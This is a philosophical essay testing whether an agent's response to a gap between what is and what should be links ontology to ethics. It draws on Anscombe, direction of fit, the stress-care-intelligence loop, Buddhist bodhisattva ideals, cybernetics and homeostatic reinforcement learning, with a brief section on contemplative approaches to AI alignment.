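# Does an agent's response to the gap between what is and what should be link ontology to ethics?

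## The argument from an agent's sense of a gap

Five researchers from Buddhist studies, artificial life and bioengineering, including Olaf Witkowski, Thomas Doctor and Elizaveta Solomonova, argued in *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023) that every intelligent agent needs to "respond to a perceived mismatch between what is and what should be". They took this as evidence of "intrinsic links between ontology and ethics", and meant the claim to apply to organisms, machines and mixtures of the two. "Autopoietic" means self-producing, as a living cell is when it keeps making its own parts.

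Ontology is the study of what exists and what kind of thing it is, which here mostly means what kind of thing an agent is. Ethics is the study of how people ought to live and what they owe one another. The two usually look like separate subjects. A zoologist can fully describe what a wolf is without any view on whether wolves ought to eat sheep, and many philosophers since David Hume have held that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is (the "is-ought gap").

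A woman working at her desk feels cold, gets up and shuts the window. An ontology of agents would classify her, presumably as an animal that has beliefs and wants and acts on them. Her act also falls under normativity, the feature of standards and reasons by which things can be correct or mistaken, or ought or ought not to be done. Her estimate of the temperature may be right or wrong, and shutting the window may be sensible or silly. Neither is a moral matter, and ethics comes in only when, say, somebody else in the room needs the air. Normativity is thus much wider than ethics, so a link between what an agent is and some standard would still fall well short of the link between ontology and ethics that Witkowski and colleagues announce.

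### Five steps

The published abstract gives the observation and the conclusion but not the steps between them. The steps below are a reconstruction, and others may be possible.

1. Every intelligent agent responds to a gap between how it registers things to be and how, for it, they should be.
2. So nobody can say what an agent is without saying what should be, for that agent.
3. So a standard belongs to the agent's own nature, and nobody has to bring one in from outside.
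4. That standard gives the agent an authoritative reason to act.
5. Reasons of this kind reach other agents as well, and so there is ethics.

An authoritative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an act, rather than one that a rule or system merely treats as counting. For example, a club may have a rule that members wear ties at dinner. Under the rule, not wearing one counts against a member, but he can still wonder whether he has any reason to care.

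The abstract's conclusions depend on the fifth step. Witkowski and colleagues recommend "integration and mutual respect" as the default between humans and technology, and an ethics that does not depend on what an agent is made of or how it came about. A private standard for each agent would not support these conclusions.

The word "nature" in the third step also needs careful reading, because the same abstract rejects permanent essences. Its model is a feedback loop of stress, care and intelligence, in which an agent is an individual only by virtue of its dynamics. The standard therefore has to belong to what the agent keeps doing, not to a fixed core, and it may shift as the agent changes.

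Step 2 is more plausible than one might expect. Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher whose book *Intention* (1957) founded the modern philosophy of action, held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Michael Thompson goes through her example in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). Someone asked why they are moving their arm up and down answers that they are pumping water, and when asked why they are doing that, answers that they are refilling the house supply. Each answer is a further description of the same action. Similarly, "she is getting up", "she is shutting the window" and "she is making the room warmer" describe the same behaviour, and someone who left out the warmth would not have understood what she was doing. At least for agents who act intentionally, then,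 a description of the agent at work does seem to include a state the agent is trying to reach, though whether that state *should* exist is a separate question.

### The shopping list

Anscombe used a shopping example to explain how one agent can hold an "is" and a "should" together without contradiction. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If both include eggs but there are none in the basket, the detective crosses out "eggs", while the shopper goes back for some. Thompson describes this as the difference between amending the list and amending the contents of the basket.

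Philosophers now call this difference "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is for the world to match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* puts believing, suspecting and expecting in the first group, and desiring, wishing and hoping in the second. The woman at her desk has one attitude of each sort, since she believes that the room is cold and wants it to be warm. The cold air supports her belief but leaves her desire unsatisfied. A gap need only be a difference like this one, between the state an agent registers as actual and the state it is disposed to bring about.

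But the usual explanation of direction of fit contains a "should," which can be read in different ways. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, distinguish a descriptive reading from a normative one. For the descriptive reading they turn to the philosopher Michael Smith, who defined the difference between belief and desire without an "ought," by what each state tends to do. A belief that the room is warm tends to disappear when its owner perceives the room as cold. A desire that the room be warm tends to survive that perception and to dispose its owner to warm the room.

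On the normative reading, the belief *ought* to give way and the world *ought* to change. Sobel and Copp think Anscombe had this in mind, since she wrote that when the shopper's basket fails to match his list "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". The list therefore sets a standard that the man can fail to meet, but failing to meet it doesn't always give him a good reason to correct the mistake. Suppose the list reads "poison, for the neighbour's dog", and he comes home with flour. He has made the mistake Anscombe describes, but nobody would conclude that he had a good reason to go back for the poison.

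Sobel and Copp reject both readings as accounts of what belief and desire are. They argue that Smith's account fails on either understanding of the perception that is supposed to remove the belief. If the perception includes believing what one sees, the definition of belief is circular. If it is a mere appearance, the definition gives wrong results. For example, an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot dry road has no tendency to stop thinking the road is dry. The normative reading says that a belief ought to be held only if it is true, while a desire may properly be unsatisfied. Sobel and Copp object that this assumes the difference between truth and satisfaction, which the reading was supposed to explain.

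These are serious objections to direction of fit as a definition. They matter much less here, because the argument requires only that agents have states of both kinds, however those are defined. But one of Sobel and Copp's examples does bear on the argument. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, and stops wanting them to win once they start losing. Her gap closes because she loses the desire. The woman at her desk could likewise get used to the cold. Since an agent can respond to a gap by giving up its goal, the existence of a gap does not settle whether the world or the goal ought to change.

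### What "should be" can mean

The phrase "what should be, for her" has at least three readings, and moral duty adds a special case of the third.

"What should be" may mean an agent's *target*, the state she is disposed to bring about or keep, whether or not it does her any good. It may instead mean her *welfare*, what is good for her, or what she has an authoritative reason to bring about. When someone shuts a window, the three usually coincide, so their differences are easy to miss. They differ if we change the room a little.

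Suppose a faulty gas heater in the corner is giving off carbon monoxide, which has no smell, and only the draught from the open window keeps the air safe. The woman doesn't know about the gas, and nothing in her is disposed to respond to it. Her target is still a warm room with the window shut. But her welfare requires the window to be open, and the gas seems to be an excellent reason not to shut it.

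Now suppose the heater has been mended and her flatmate, who has asthma, is varnishing a chair in the same room. If she shuts the window, the fumes will make him ill. This time shutting it would serve both her target and her welfare, since the warmth would do her good. Yet most people would say that she ought to leave it open, or at least speak to him before she shuts it. That "ought" is a moral duty, which is one kind of authoritative reason. It is clearly not the only kind, because the gas gave her a reason that concerned only her own life. The varnish example shows that her welfare does not settle what she has most reason to do. It leaves open the harder question of whether her welfare always gives her *some* reason.

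The argument is invalid, but it might look valid because it shifts between readings of "should be". A short version has three steps: (1) the woman responds to a difference between how the room is and how it should be; (2) so the room should be warm; (3) so she has a reason to shut the window. In step 1, "should be" describes her target, and the claim is true. In step 2, "for her" has dropped out, so "should be" sounds like a verdict that anyone might share. Step 3 follows from that verdict but not from her target.

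The word "for" makes the slide easier, since "what should be, for her" can mean what should be *by her lights* or what would be *good for her*. "Perceived" in the original wording also makes it easier, since perceiving a mismatch can mean detecting a real one or only seeming to detect one, as with the puddle.

A fair test of the argument is to give "should be" the same meaning in all five steps. If it means the target, the first three steps are plausible, but the fourth is a new claim that they don't support. If it means welfare, the first step fails, because the woman beside the faulty heater responds to a gap by moving away from what is good for her. If it means what there is authoritative reason to bring about, then every intelligent agent responds to real reasons, which is hard to believe of the man with the poison.

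*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues 2022), an earlier article by the same authors, uses "should" in the first sense but also drifts between senses. In one passage, someone vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for his own pleasure, in pursuit of his "individual version of what should/must be the case". This "should" can only mean his target, since the authors plainly do not think the tyrant is right about what should be the case. Elsewhere the article measures an agent's stress, its name for the gap, by the distance from an "optimal" state, a "desired" one and "life-optimal conditions", as if these were the same.

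The argument is missing a premise that would take us from an agent's target to an authoritative reason, but that doesn't make its conclusion false. Constitutivists offer such a premise. They ground norms that have authority over agents in what makes something an agent or an action.

### Is wanting already a judgement?

A quicker way to supply the missing step would be to say that nobody can have a target without judging it good. The evaluation would then be present from the first step, not introduced later without justification. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of mind and action, came close to this view. He suggested that a cook who wants to improve the taste of a stew would naturally express that desire in words such as "it is desirable to improve the taste".

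Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, thinks this is a confusion, and he traces it to direction of fit. To desire something is to regard it as *to be made true*, and he says it is tempting to equate that with judging it good. A cruder view, that to desire something is to accept the proposition that it would be good, fails because a small child wants things long before it has the concept of their being worth wanting. The version based on direction of fit escapes that objection because it puts the goodness in how the child regards the thing, not in a proposition the child would have to grasp. Velleman argues against this version from fantasy. Someone who fantasises about winning a race regards the win, within the fantasy, as true, but does not judge that it is true. Belief amounts to a judgement because believers regulate their beliefs by evidence, in a way designed to get the truth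 right. So desire would amount to a value judgement only if people regulated their desires in a way designed to track what really is to be brought about. Velleman finds no sign that they must. Desire seems instead to track what is attainable, since we do not desire what we take to be impossible or already the case, though we may wish for the impossible and be glad of what is already so.

He concedes that having a desire often gives a person a reason to act, which matters for step 4. The reason might be, for instance, the fact that she has the desire, and she could be unaware of that fact while the desire moves her. So the woman's wanting to be warm may well count in favour of shutting the window. If so, it does not count *because* wanting is a way of seeing value, and the argument still lacks an explanation of why it counts.

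Lauria (2017) takes the opposite view in *The “Guise of the Ought-to-Be”*. He agrees that a desire is not a positive evaluation. We can value what we already have, as when someone is happy that a friend is on her side, but it is odd to say "I want to see Niagara Falls" while looking at them. He also denies that a desire is a disposition to act. His example is a Romeo whose depression has taken away every such disposition but who still wants Juliet to fare well. Lauria concludes that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be.

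If he is right, then "what should be" in the 2023 sentence is literally part of how any desiring agent sees the world, which makes step 2 much stronger. But it also weakens step 1 somewhat, because the depressed Romeo registers this kind of mismatch and does not respond to it.

Step 4 gains very little. Representing a road as wet does not make it wet, and representing a state as what ought to be does not make it what ought to be. Lauria accepts this. He holds that desires can be incorrect and still come true, and that, all things considered, the world should not conform to immoral ones. He adds that the world should conform even to those *as far as their satisfaction is concerned*, and a defender of the argument could try to find a faint reason in that. It looks to me more like the shopping list again, a standard that comes with any desire and determines when that desire is satisfied.

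But suppose step 4 succeeds, and the cold gives the woman a real reason to shut the window. Her flatmate, who is warm enough, can admit that she has this reason and go on varnishing. The gap he is responding to is between a bare chair and a finished one, and her shivering is not part of it. Step 5 requires her reason to become a reason for him as well, and the observation that each agent responds to its own gap doesn't explain how that happens.

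## The stress-care-intelligence loop

The woman's shivering would matter to her flatmate if it registered with him as his own discomfort does. The five authors have a model that allows for this, and they think it happened when single cells first joined into bodies. Doctor and colleagues set out most of the model's parts in 2022. A year later, *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* combined them as the "SCI loop", for stress, care and intelligence.

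In this model, stress is the gap between a system's current and optimal states. Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the degree of an agent's capacity to identify stress and work towards relief. If "optimal" means the temperature the woman at her desk wants, she is under stress whenever the room is colder than that, even if she is in a good mood. She cares, in the sense that she gets up because of the cold, and she shows a little intelligence in thinking of the window.

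Each part of the loop is supposed to enlarge the next. Stress gives an agent something to care about, and an agent that cares looks for relief and gets better at finding it. A more capable agent can then take on larger goals, so more can go wrong. If the woman learns how the building's heating works, she may start to worry about the boiler, and then about next winter's gas bill. Doctor and colleagues accept this consequence, holding that growing intelligence never brings lasting peace and that the loop either breaks down or goes on without end. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), by their co-author Michael Levin, adds that stress holds an agent together. A body has many parts that sense and act on different things, and a shared stress signal ties them into one loop with a larger purpose.

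Because these definitions don't mention cells, brains or silicon, Doctor and colleagues apply them to all three. For a bacterium, the gap may be between the sugar around it and the sugar it needs. For a machine-learning program, they identify the counterparts of stress as negative reward and the loss function, which measures how far the program's output is from the expected one. They also describe stress as passing from a person to a machine, because a user's instructions turn an unmet wish into something for the machine to reduce.

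They also argue for ignoring what an agent is made of. Suppose surgeons replace a man's kidney with an engineered one. His wife presumably still owes him everything she did before. Suppose the surgeons then replace more organs, then part of his brain, and finally all of it, and everything works as it did. No operation obviously ends her duties. This is a decent reason to think that what a person is made of does not determine what others owe him, though it doesn't show what does.

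The word "stress" is more troublesome. Doctor and colleagues offer it as a translation of the Sanskrit *duḥkha*, which other translators often render as "suffering", and they describe it as "essentially, unhappiness". If every gap were a kind of suffering, there would be an obvious moral reason to close gaps. But their definition requires only a difference between two states. A program with a high loss meets this definition, but as far as anyone knows it is not unhappy.

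### From making to self-making

The 2023 paper approaches the loop through the philosopher Martin Heidegger and a transition from *poiesis* to *autopoiesis*. Poiesis is making or bringing forth, as when a potter makes a bowl. Autopoiesis, a term of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, is self-making. A cell must keep making its own parts or it soon stops being a cell, while a finished bowl no longer needs the potter. Enactivists, who treat thinking as the activity of a living body, took up this idea.

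Part of being a cell is having to keep making its own parts, which it may fail to do. This makes self-production a promising place to look for a "should". But tumour cells also keep making their own parts, and it isn't obvious that an oncologist who stops them has done anything regrettable.

*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) borrows from Heidegger more concretely. It describes simulated agents that are part of their environment and tend towards terminal states, so they have something to lose. Their drive, inspired by Nietzsche's will to power, is "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. The paper explores whether this drive could support care for self and others. An agent with that drive might well look after others who are useful to it, but it is much less clear whether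 it would look after those who aren't.

*Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* builds the loop on the same observation about mismatches that it offers as evidence of a link between ontology and ethics, so the loop cannot serve as independent evidence for that link. At most, it adds an account of how concern could spread from one agent to another.

The Buddhist denial of a lasting self helps support that account. Doctor and colleagues hold that agents construct the self as a model, using the same machinery for themselves as for others. They point to the caterpillar, whose body and brain are rapidly remodelled into a butterfly's, and to every animal that was once a single egg cell. SCI loops have no fixed core either, so the 2023 paper calls them "intrinsically integrative". People and their machines pass stress back and forth and can form larger loops, and the paper concludes that neither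 should be subservient to the other.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the capacity to merge. A large firm that absorbs a small one has integrated with it thoroughly, but may have shown it no respect.

### The care light cone

In physics, the light cone of an event contains everything that a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach from the event, and everything from which such a signal could have reached it. Doctor and colleagues adapt this idea to compare very different agents. They plot space on one axis and time on the other, and mark the extent of the largest goals that an agent can pursue.

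A bacterium's region is tiny. The bacterium can try to manage the sugar concentration near it, with a little memory and prediction. A dog's region is larger, but a dog probably cannot care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months. People can have goals that outlast their own lives, including goals that look fundamentally unachievable.

This "care light cone" differs from the agent's physical light cone, which contains the states it could reach. An agent may care about a state it cannot reach, and it may be able to reach states it has never thought of. The paper illustrates both cases with chess. A player may be set on a ladder checkmate, in which heavy pieces drive the king to the edge of the board, after she has lost the rooks and queen she needs for it. That checkmate is inside her care cone but outside her physical one. The rules may also allow her another winning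 sequence that is too long for her to see, which is inside her physical cone but outside her care cone.

The article is somewhat inconsistent about what the cone measures. Early on, an agent cares about "what you actively spend energy on trying to achieve". Later, a person who takes the bodhisattva's vow to help all beings acquires an infinite cone "by simply committing". Yet the article acknowledges that he will probably notice no such extension at the ceremony and will go on much as before. If care is measured by energy spent, his cone has hardly changed by the next morning, but if professed goals are enough, acquiring a very large cone takes little effort.

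A stranger difficulty arises when the care cone is infinite. Doctor and colleagues write that goals cease to exist when the cone shrinks to a point, and also when it extends over the whole space of possible states. Yet they draw the bodhisattva's cone as all-encompassing, and the bodhisattva surely has a goal.

Separating an agent's range of concern from its preferences within that range could avoid the contradiction. A perfect chess player would take every possible position into account and still want only the ones that lead to a win. If she wanted all positions equally, she would have no reason to prefer one move to another. So a cone that covers everything makes sense as a range of concern, but it then leaves out the agent's preferences, which matter a great deal.

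### Sensors that face outwards

An organism keeps its own states in order through modular loops of sensing and correcting. Doctor and colleagues claim that these loops can extend to caring for others, and that the only change needed is for the organism's inward-facing sensors to take in information about others' states as well.

Their best example comes from cells. Most chemical signals reach a cell from outside and are picked up by its receptors. Some neighbouring cells, however, are connected by gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. An injury may set off a spike of calcium in one cell, and when the calcium reaches a neighbour, nothing about it shows which cell was injured. The neighbour therefore responds as it would to its own injury. Coupled cells cannot hide information from each other, or harm each other without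 being affected themselves within seconds. Together they can pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as growing a certain number of fingers. When the coupling fails, cells may go back to behaving like single-celled organisms and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings, which is one route to cancer.

This mechanism passes trouble from one cell to another because the calcium that enters the neighbour becomes the neighbour's own trouble. Sensing another's stress would not be enough to do this. A poker player, for example, studies his opponent's face for signs of distress and is pleased to find them, because they help him win the opponent's money.

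So the outward sensor has to feed into the loop that relieves the agent's own stress, and that loop has to treat the other's distress as something to reduce. Doctor and colleagues may already intend this, since they speak of including others' states in one's own stress-reduction loops. But the flatmate who finds the woman's shivering unpleasant can still relieve his own stress by shutting the door on her. Unlike coupled cells, people nearly always have that option.

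The cells also fall short as a model of ethics. Doctor and colleagues say that the cells don't become less selfish but serve a larger self. That may explain cooperation well, but it doesn't explain what anyone owes to somebody who remains separate and wants something else, such as a flatmate who wants to varnish a chair.

### Four commitments

In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a bodhisattva pursues complete awakening to help every sentient being throughout space and time. Doctor and colleagues argue that this commitment produces the greatest intelligence, and defend the claim by comparing the bodhisattva with three imagined rivals.

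One rival to the bodhisattva pledges to know everything there is to know. His pledge is as broad as the bodhisattva's but includes no explicit drive to change anything, and the paper suggests that pursuing knowledge for its own sake may lead to passivity. Another rival vows to subjugate everyone for his own pleasure. His ambition sounds infinite, but it serves only his own needs, which are limited and fairly predictable because people mostly want the same things, such as wealth and health. The bodhisattva has to discover and meet the needs of endlessly many different beings.

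The last rival is Māra, the demon who tried to distract the Buddha on the eve of his awakening. Māra wants nothing for himself. Doctor and colleagues word his pledge as "Wherever there are beings, let me prevent their awakening!" They think his cone is larger than the conqueror's because he attends to every being. They still place him below the bodhisattva because he only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less measuring and modifying than open-ended transformation.

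These reasons all concern how much an agent has to find out and change, not whether anybody is better off. The authors call Māra "pure evil" but still rank him above a man who is merely selfish, so their scale cannot be a scale of goodness. At most, it shows how demanding a commitment is.

Even as a scale of difficulty, it may not favour the bodhisattva. Māra wants to keep things as they are, as a gaoler does, but a gaoler with clever prisoners has to think of every escape route before they do. Māra has to hold back infinitely many beings, some of them helped by bodhisattvas, and he has to create a new obstacle for each new path to awakening.

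Doctor and colleagues could answer that harm is generally easier than help. Anyone can stop a watch by dropping it, but mending it takes a watchmaker. Their comparison of Māra with entropy and inertia fits this answer, since decay requires no knowledge of what decays. The answer is surely right about crude harm.

But a more inventive Māra could vow to find the particular misery that would hurt each being most, and to invent a new one whenever that being adapts. He would have to know every being as intimately as the bodhisattva does. His project would have no final state and would transform the world without end. By every reason given for the size of the bodhisattva's cone, his is just as large. Yet he is plainly worse because he wishes these beings ill, and the size of his cone does not reflect that.

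The authors still need care to carry moral weight. They propose that our moral duty towards any being depends on how much care it can show, now or potentially, for the beings around it. The word "potentially" covers infants. It doesn't obviously cover an old man in severe pain who has never cared about anyone and never will, yet most people would think his pain gives a passing doctor as good a reason to treat him as anyone else's would. The bodhisattva would agree, since the vow covers all sentient beings unconditionally. The proposal is therefore in tension with the ideal it is supposed to express.

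### Care as a design for machines

In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (also known as *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*), Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. They recommend building four Buddhist principles into such systems. Mindfulness is continuous awareness of one's own inner processes, and emptiness is the recognition that goals and beliefs are provisional. Non-duality loosens the boundary between self and other. "Boundless care", which builds on Doctor and colleagues, is unconditional care for the flourishing of all beings.

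They illustrate boundless care with an equation from active inference, a theory on which a brain or machine perceives and acts so as to reduce the mismatch between its model and what it senses:

$$F_{\text{care}} = \int q(s,w,u)\,\ln\frac{q(s,w,u)}{p(o\mid s,w,\gamma_w)\,p(s,w\mid u)\,p(u)}\;ds\,dw\,du$$

Here *s* stands for the system's own states, *w* for the well-being of others, *u* for the system's possible actions and *o* for its observations. The function *q* is the system's current estimate of *s*, *w* and *u*, and *p* is its model of how these three relate to each other and produce its observations. The system tries to minimize *F*, which roughly means bringing the estimate into line with the model and the observations. The "precision" γ_w is the weight the system gives to evidence about others' well-being, and Laukkonen and colleagues would set it high for signs of distress.

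A high precision makes the system heed distress, as the poker player does, but doesn't determine what the system will do about it. In active inference a goal usually enters as a prior, a built-in expectation that the system acts to fulfil, and in this equation expectations about others' well-being belong in *p*(*s*, *w* | *u*). The system's benevolence therefore comes from the designer's choice of prior. If the designer makes well-being the expected state, the system has reason to help. If the designer makes misery the expected state and leaves the precision just as high, the same equation describes a mechanical Māra that acts to bring misery about.

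Laukkonen and colleagues see part of this problem. They warn of "cold wisdom", in which a practitioner or system grasps emptiness and non-duality without becoming compassionate, and concede that these two insights alone may not ensure benevolent motives. They include boundless care in their list to supply the missing compassion.

They also ran a pilot test in which they prompted GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, to reflect on the contemplative principles. They measured it on AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely chatbots respond to hazardous requests, and report that the prompts improved its performance, particularly when combined.

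This finding about prompts may be useful, but it provides very little evidence on whether agency and ethics are linked. GPT-4o was trained on human writing, in which talk of compassion tends to appear alongside harmless advice, so a prompt about compassion should make harmless answers more likely even if agency and ethics are not linked. In addition, the people who made the benchmark set its standard of safety. A better test would leave out all moral language, give an agent sensors for others' states, and check whether it starts to help them, as some simulations of shared stress try to do.

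### Drug cartels and doctors

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) starts from almost the same observation as the five authors but concludes that caring is "morally neutral". Rousse, a philosopher in the tradition of Heidegger, holds that to care is to find that people, projects and things matter. Caring lets us see that a situation falls short of our standards and turn towards a better one. This shortfall is very nearly the mismatch between what is and what should be. His example of caring's neutrality is the drug cartel, whose members can be as devoted to their work, and get as much direction in life from it, as the staff of Médecins Sans Frontières.

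The cartel is in some ways a better example than Māra, because nobody can dismiss it as mythology. Its members may be very loyal to each other, plan years ahead and closely track what a whole city fears, and they use this wide range of concern to extort money.

Rousse thinks care becomes ethical only if it also respects constraints of accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination, so that what matters to one group stays answerable to the claims of others. He sketches these constraints only briefly and doesn't derive them from caring. If he is right, ethics begins with the claims other people have on us, and an agent can care intensely without recognising any of those claims.

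Even a thicker notion of care than the one Rousse chose would not guarantee good goals. His earlier essay, *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025), hints at such a notion when it discusses the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that converts the whole planet into paperclips because someone told it to make them. By the measure of Doctor and colleagues, this machine has a planet-sized cone. Rousse treats it as a case of efficiency without care, since it never asks why its goal matters or for whose sake. But an agent can ask these questions and still reach a bad answer, as a cartel boss might if he wondered what his life was for and concluded that it was for the cartel.

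### The best reply

Doctor and colleagues could say that these objections ignore their definition of care as concern for *relieving* stress. Māra wants other beings' stress to continue, so by that definition he does not care about them, however closely he watches them, and the cartel does not care about the city.

This is a fair reading of the definition, but it means their loop no longer applies to every intelligent agent. They want all such agents to care, from the bacterium upwards, and in that sense caring means spending effort to close one's own gap. Māra does this too, since for him a being on the verge of awakening is a gap between what is and what should be. They also want care to be the basis of ethics, and for that it must mean concern for others' relief, which many agents lack. "Care" therefore can't keep one meaning throughout without either including Māra or excluding the bacterium.

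A stronger reply rests on the denial of a lasting self. Every agent already works to relieve its own stress. If no self endures, the agent who benefits tomorrow from today's effort is not strictly the one who made it. The woman who shuts the window is then already helping someone other than her present self, and she seems to have no deep reason to help only the later stages of one particular body. To be consistent, she would treat her flatmate's stress as she treats her own. Doctor and colleagues come close to this argument when they say that the mechanisms by which an agent relieves its own stress can extend to other selves, even though the beneficiary is impermanent in either case.

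The reply also applies to Māra. Each agent prefers relief in its own case, and the denial of self removes the excuse for reversing that preference for others. If Māra relieved his own frustration while prolonging everyone else's, he would be relying on a distinction between self and others that doesn't exist.

The argument depends on a contested account of persons. A critic can grant that no permanent self exists and still hold that memory, intention and a single nervous system connect the woman's present to her future, and that she shares none of these with her flatmate. Those ties may justify some special concern for her own future. Even a correct insight might not change what people do. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that people can misuse contemplative insights, and that there is little direct evidence that people behave more kindly after non-dual insights.

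The reply also bases the link between ontology and ethics on a truth about selves, one that "ordinary" beings have not deeply understood by the paper's own account. The link no longer rests on the fact that agents respond to gaps, since a bacterium, a conqueror and Māra all do that. This would still connect what exists to how to live, arguably in a more interesting way than the sentence about mismatches suggests.

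The argument is weakest in the woman's own case. She could treat like cases alike by no longer minding her own stress or anyone else's. The argument can rule this out only if her stress is worth relieving in the first place, and the loop shows only that she is disposed to relieve it.

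## Thermostats, thirsty agents and reward maximisers

A thermostat set to 20 degrees is also disposed to respond to a cold room. It switches the boiler on when the air cools to 18 and off once the room is warm. Hardly anyone thinks it has a reason to do this. Yet it seems to fit the first step of the 2023 argument, that every intelligent agent responds to a gap between what is and what, for it, should be. Doctor and colleagues count bacteria as intelligent, so their standard is not high, though one could still deny that a thermostat meets it. If the first step covers thermostats, its "should" must mean something fairly modest.

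### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to define purpose by what a thing does, ignoring what it is made of and how it works inside. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell got there. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

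"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully but a clock does not, because the clock's hands are not moving towards a final position, even though people make clocks for a purpose.

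The essay's more exact notion is negative feedback, in which a thing's present distance from its goal controls what it does next, so that signals from the goal restrain movement that would overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues explain this partly through its failures. A machine that chases a moving light and corrects too strongly will swing past it, correct even more strongly the other way, and finally miss. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback.

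This is close to the first step of the 2023 argument, made eighty years earlier. The torpedo's error is a gap, and the torpedo responds to it. But the essay also describes a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to reach the snake's muscles in time to correct the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues classify the strike as purposeful behaviour *without* feedback, although they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. In a close reading of the essay in the doctoral thesis *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) suggests that "feedback" has two meanings here, since a signal from the prey sets off the strike but doesn't guide it. "Responds to a gap" has the same two meanings. The snake responds to a gap if noticing the frog is enough, but not if responding requires correcting the strike on the way.

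### Is this purpose too cheap?

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the essay's definitions were far too broad. The essay defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a motionless object would "behave" whenever the things around it moved. Taylor also noted that the essay never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. A lorry with a jammed accelerator that runs into a wall has reached a definite relation to the wall, but reaching the wall was not its purpose. Taylor suspected that anyone who picks out the goal of an inanimate thing is tacitly bringing in human purposes.

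Rosenblueth and Wiener, who had co-written the essay, replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in it. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if machinery were steering instead of a driver. The example is a good one because the man is in the same danger either way. But Nahas reports that they also widened the class of purposeful things to include a compass needle, which rather supports Taylor's point.

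The car and the lorry still differ in a way that anyone can check without knowing who built them. If the man dodges, the car turns after him, whereas the lorry would carry on if somebody moved the wall. William James described a similar test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press for ever against a card in the way, but Romeo soon finds a way round a wall between him and Juliet. On this test, a thing has a target to the extent that it reaches the same end from different starting points and past different obstacles. Torpedoes do fairly well, while the needle can do little more than swing back after a knock.

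So Taylor's objection does not show that targets are imaginary, but it does raise the question of whose "should" a machine's target expresses. Suppose the thermostat's dial has slipped, so that it reads 20 while the device holds the room at 16. The householder is right to complain that the thermostat is wrong, because she bought it to keep the room at the temperature on the dial. But the thermostat is disposed to bring about a room at 16 degrees, and it does that perfectly, so the standard it fails to meet is the householder's.

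Nahas connects this with Aristotle's and Kant's distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose. A knife gets its purpose from its maker or user, while an organism seems to have purposes through its own activity. He argues that extrinsic purpose can't be the only kind, because it depends on somebody who already has purposes. That seems right about knives and dials, but a cybernetician could answer that the householder is herself a more elaborate feedback system, and that setting thermostats is one of her outputs. Nahas would then want to know where in this system to find someone who has the goals.

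The second step of the argument, that describing an agent means saying what should be for it, already looks doubtful for simple devices. *The Things We Do* uses the flush toilet as an everyday example of a feedback device, related to the constant-level vessel that Ktesibios devised for his water clock. A plumber can explain the toilet completely by causes: the float drops, the valve opens, water comes in, the float rises and the valve shuts. If he adds that the tank is supposed to be full, he is talking about what its owners want from it.

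### Thirst as a distance

An animal's need for water doesn't depend on an owner. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin modelled such needs mathematically in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). In homeostasis, the body keeps its temperature, water and other conditions near certain levels. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most reinforcement learning models assume that food or water is rewarding, but Keramati and Gutkin derive the reward from the state of the body.

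Their model describes the body at time *t* by a list of levels, $H_t = (h_{1,t}, h_{2,t}, \dots)$, each with a set point $h_i^*$. The drive *D* is the distance of the body from its set point, and the reward *r* is the amount by which *D* falls. They allow several measures of distance. With the ordinary Euclidean one,

$$D(H_t)=\sqrt{\sum_i \left(h_i^*-h_{i,t}\right)^2}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1}).$$

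Suppose a rat has two levels, water and food energy, with the set point at (10, 10). It is now at (7, 6), 3 units short of water and 4 short of energy, so *D* = √(9 + 16) = 5. A drink takes it to (10, 6), which reduces *D* to 4 and earns a reward of 1. If the rat had eaten first, reaching (7, 10), the meal would have earned 2, and the same drink afterwards would have earned 3. A drink that took a fully satisfied rat to (13, 10) would earn −3. The value of water therefore depends on the rat's state, as it does for real animals.

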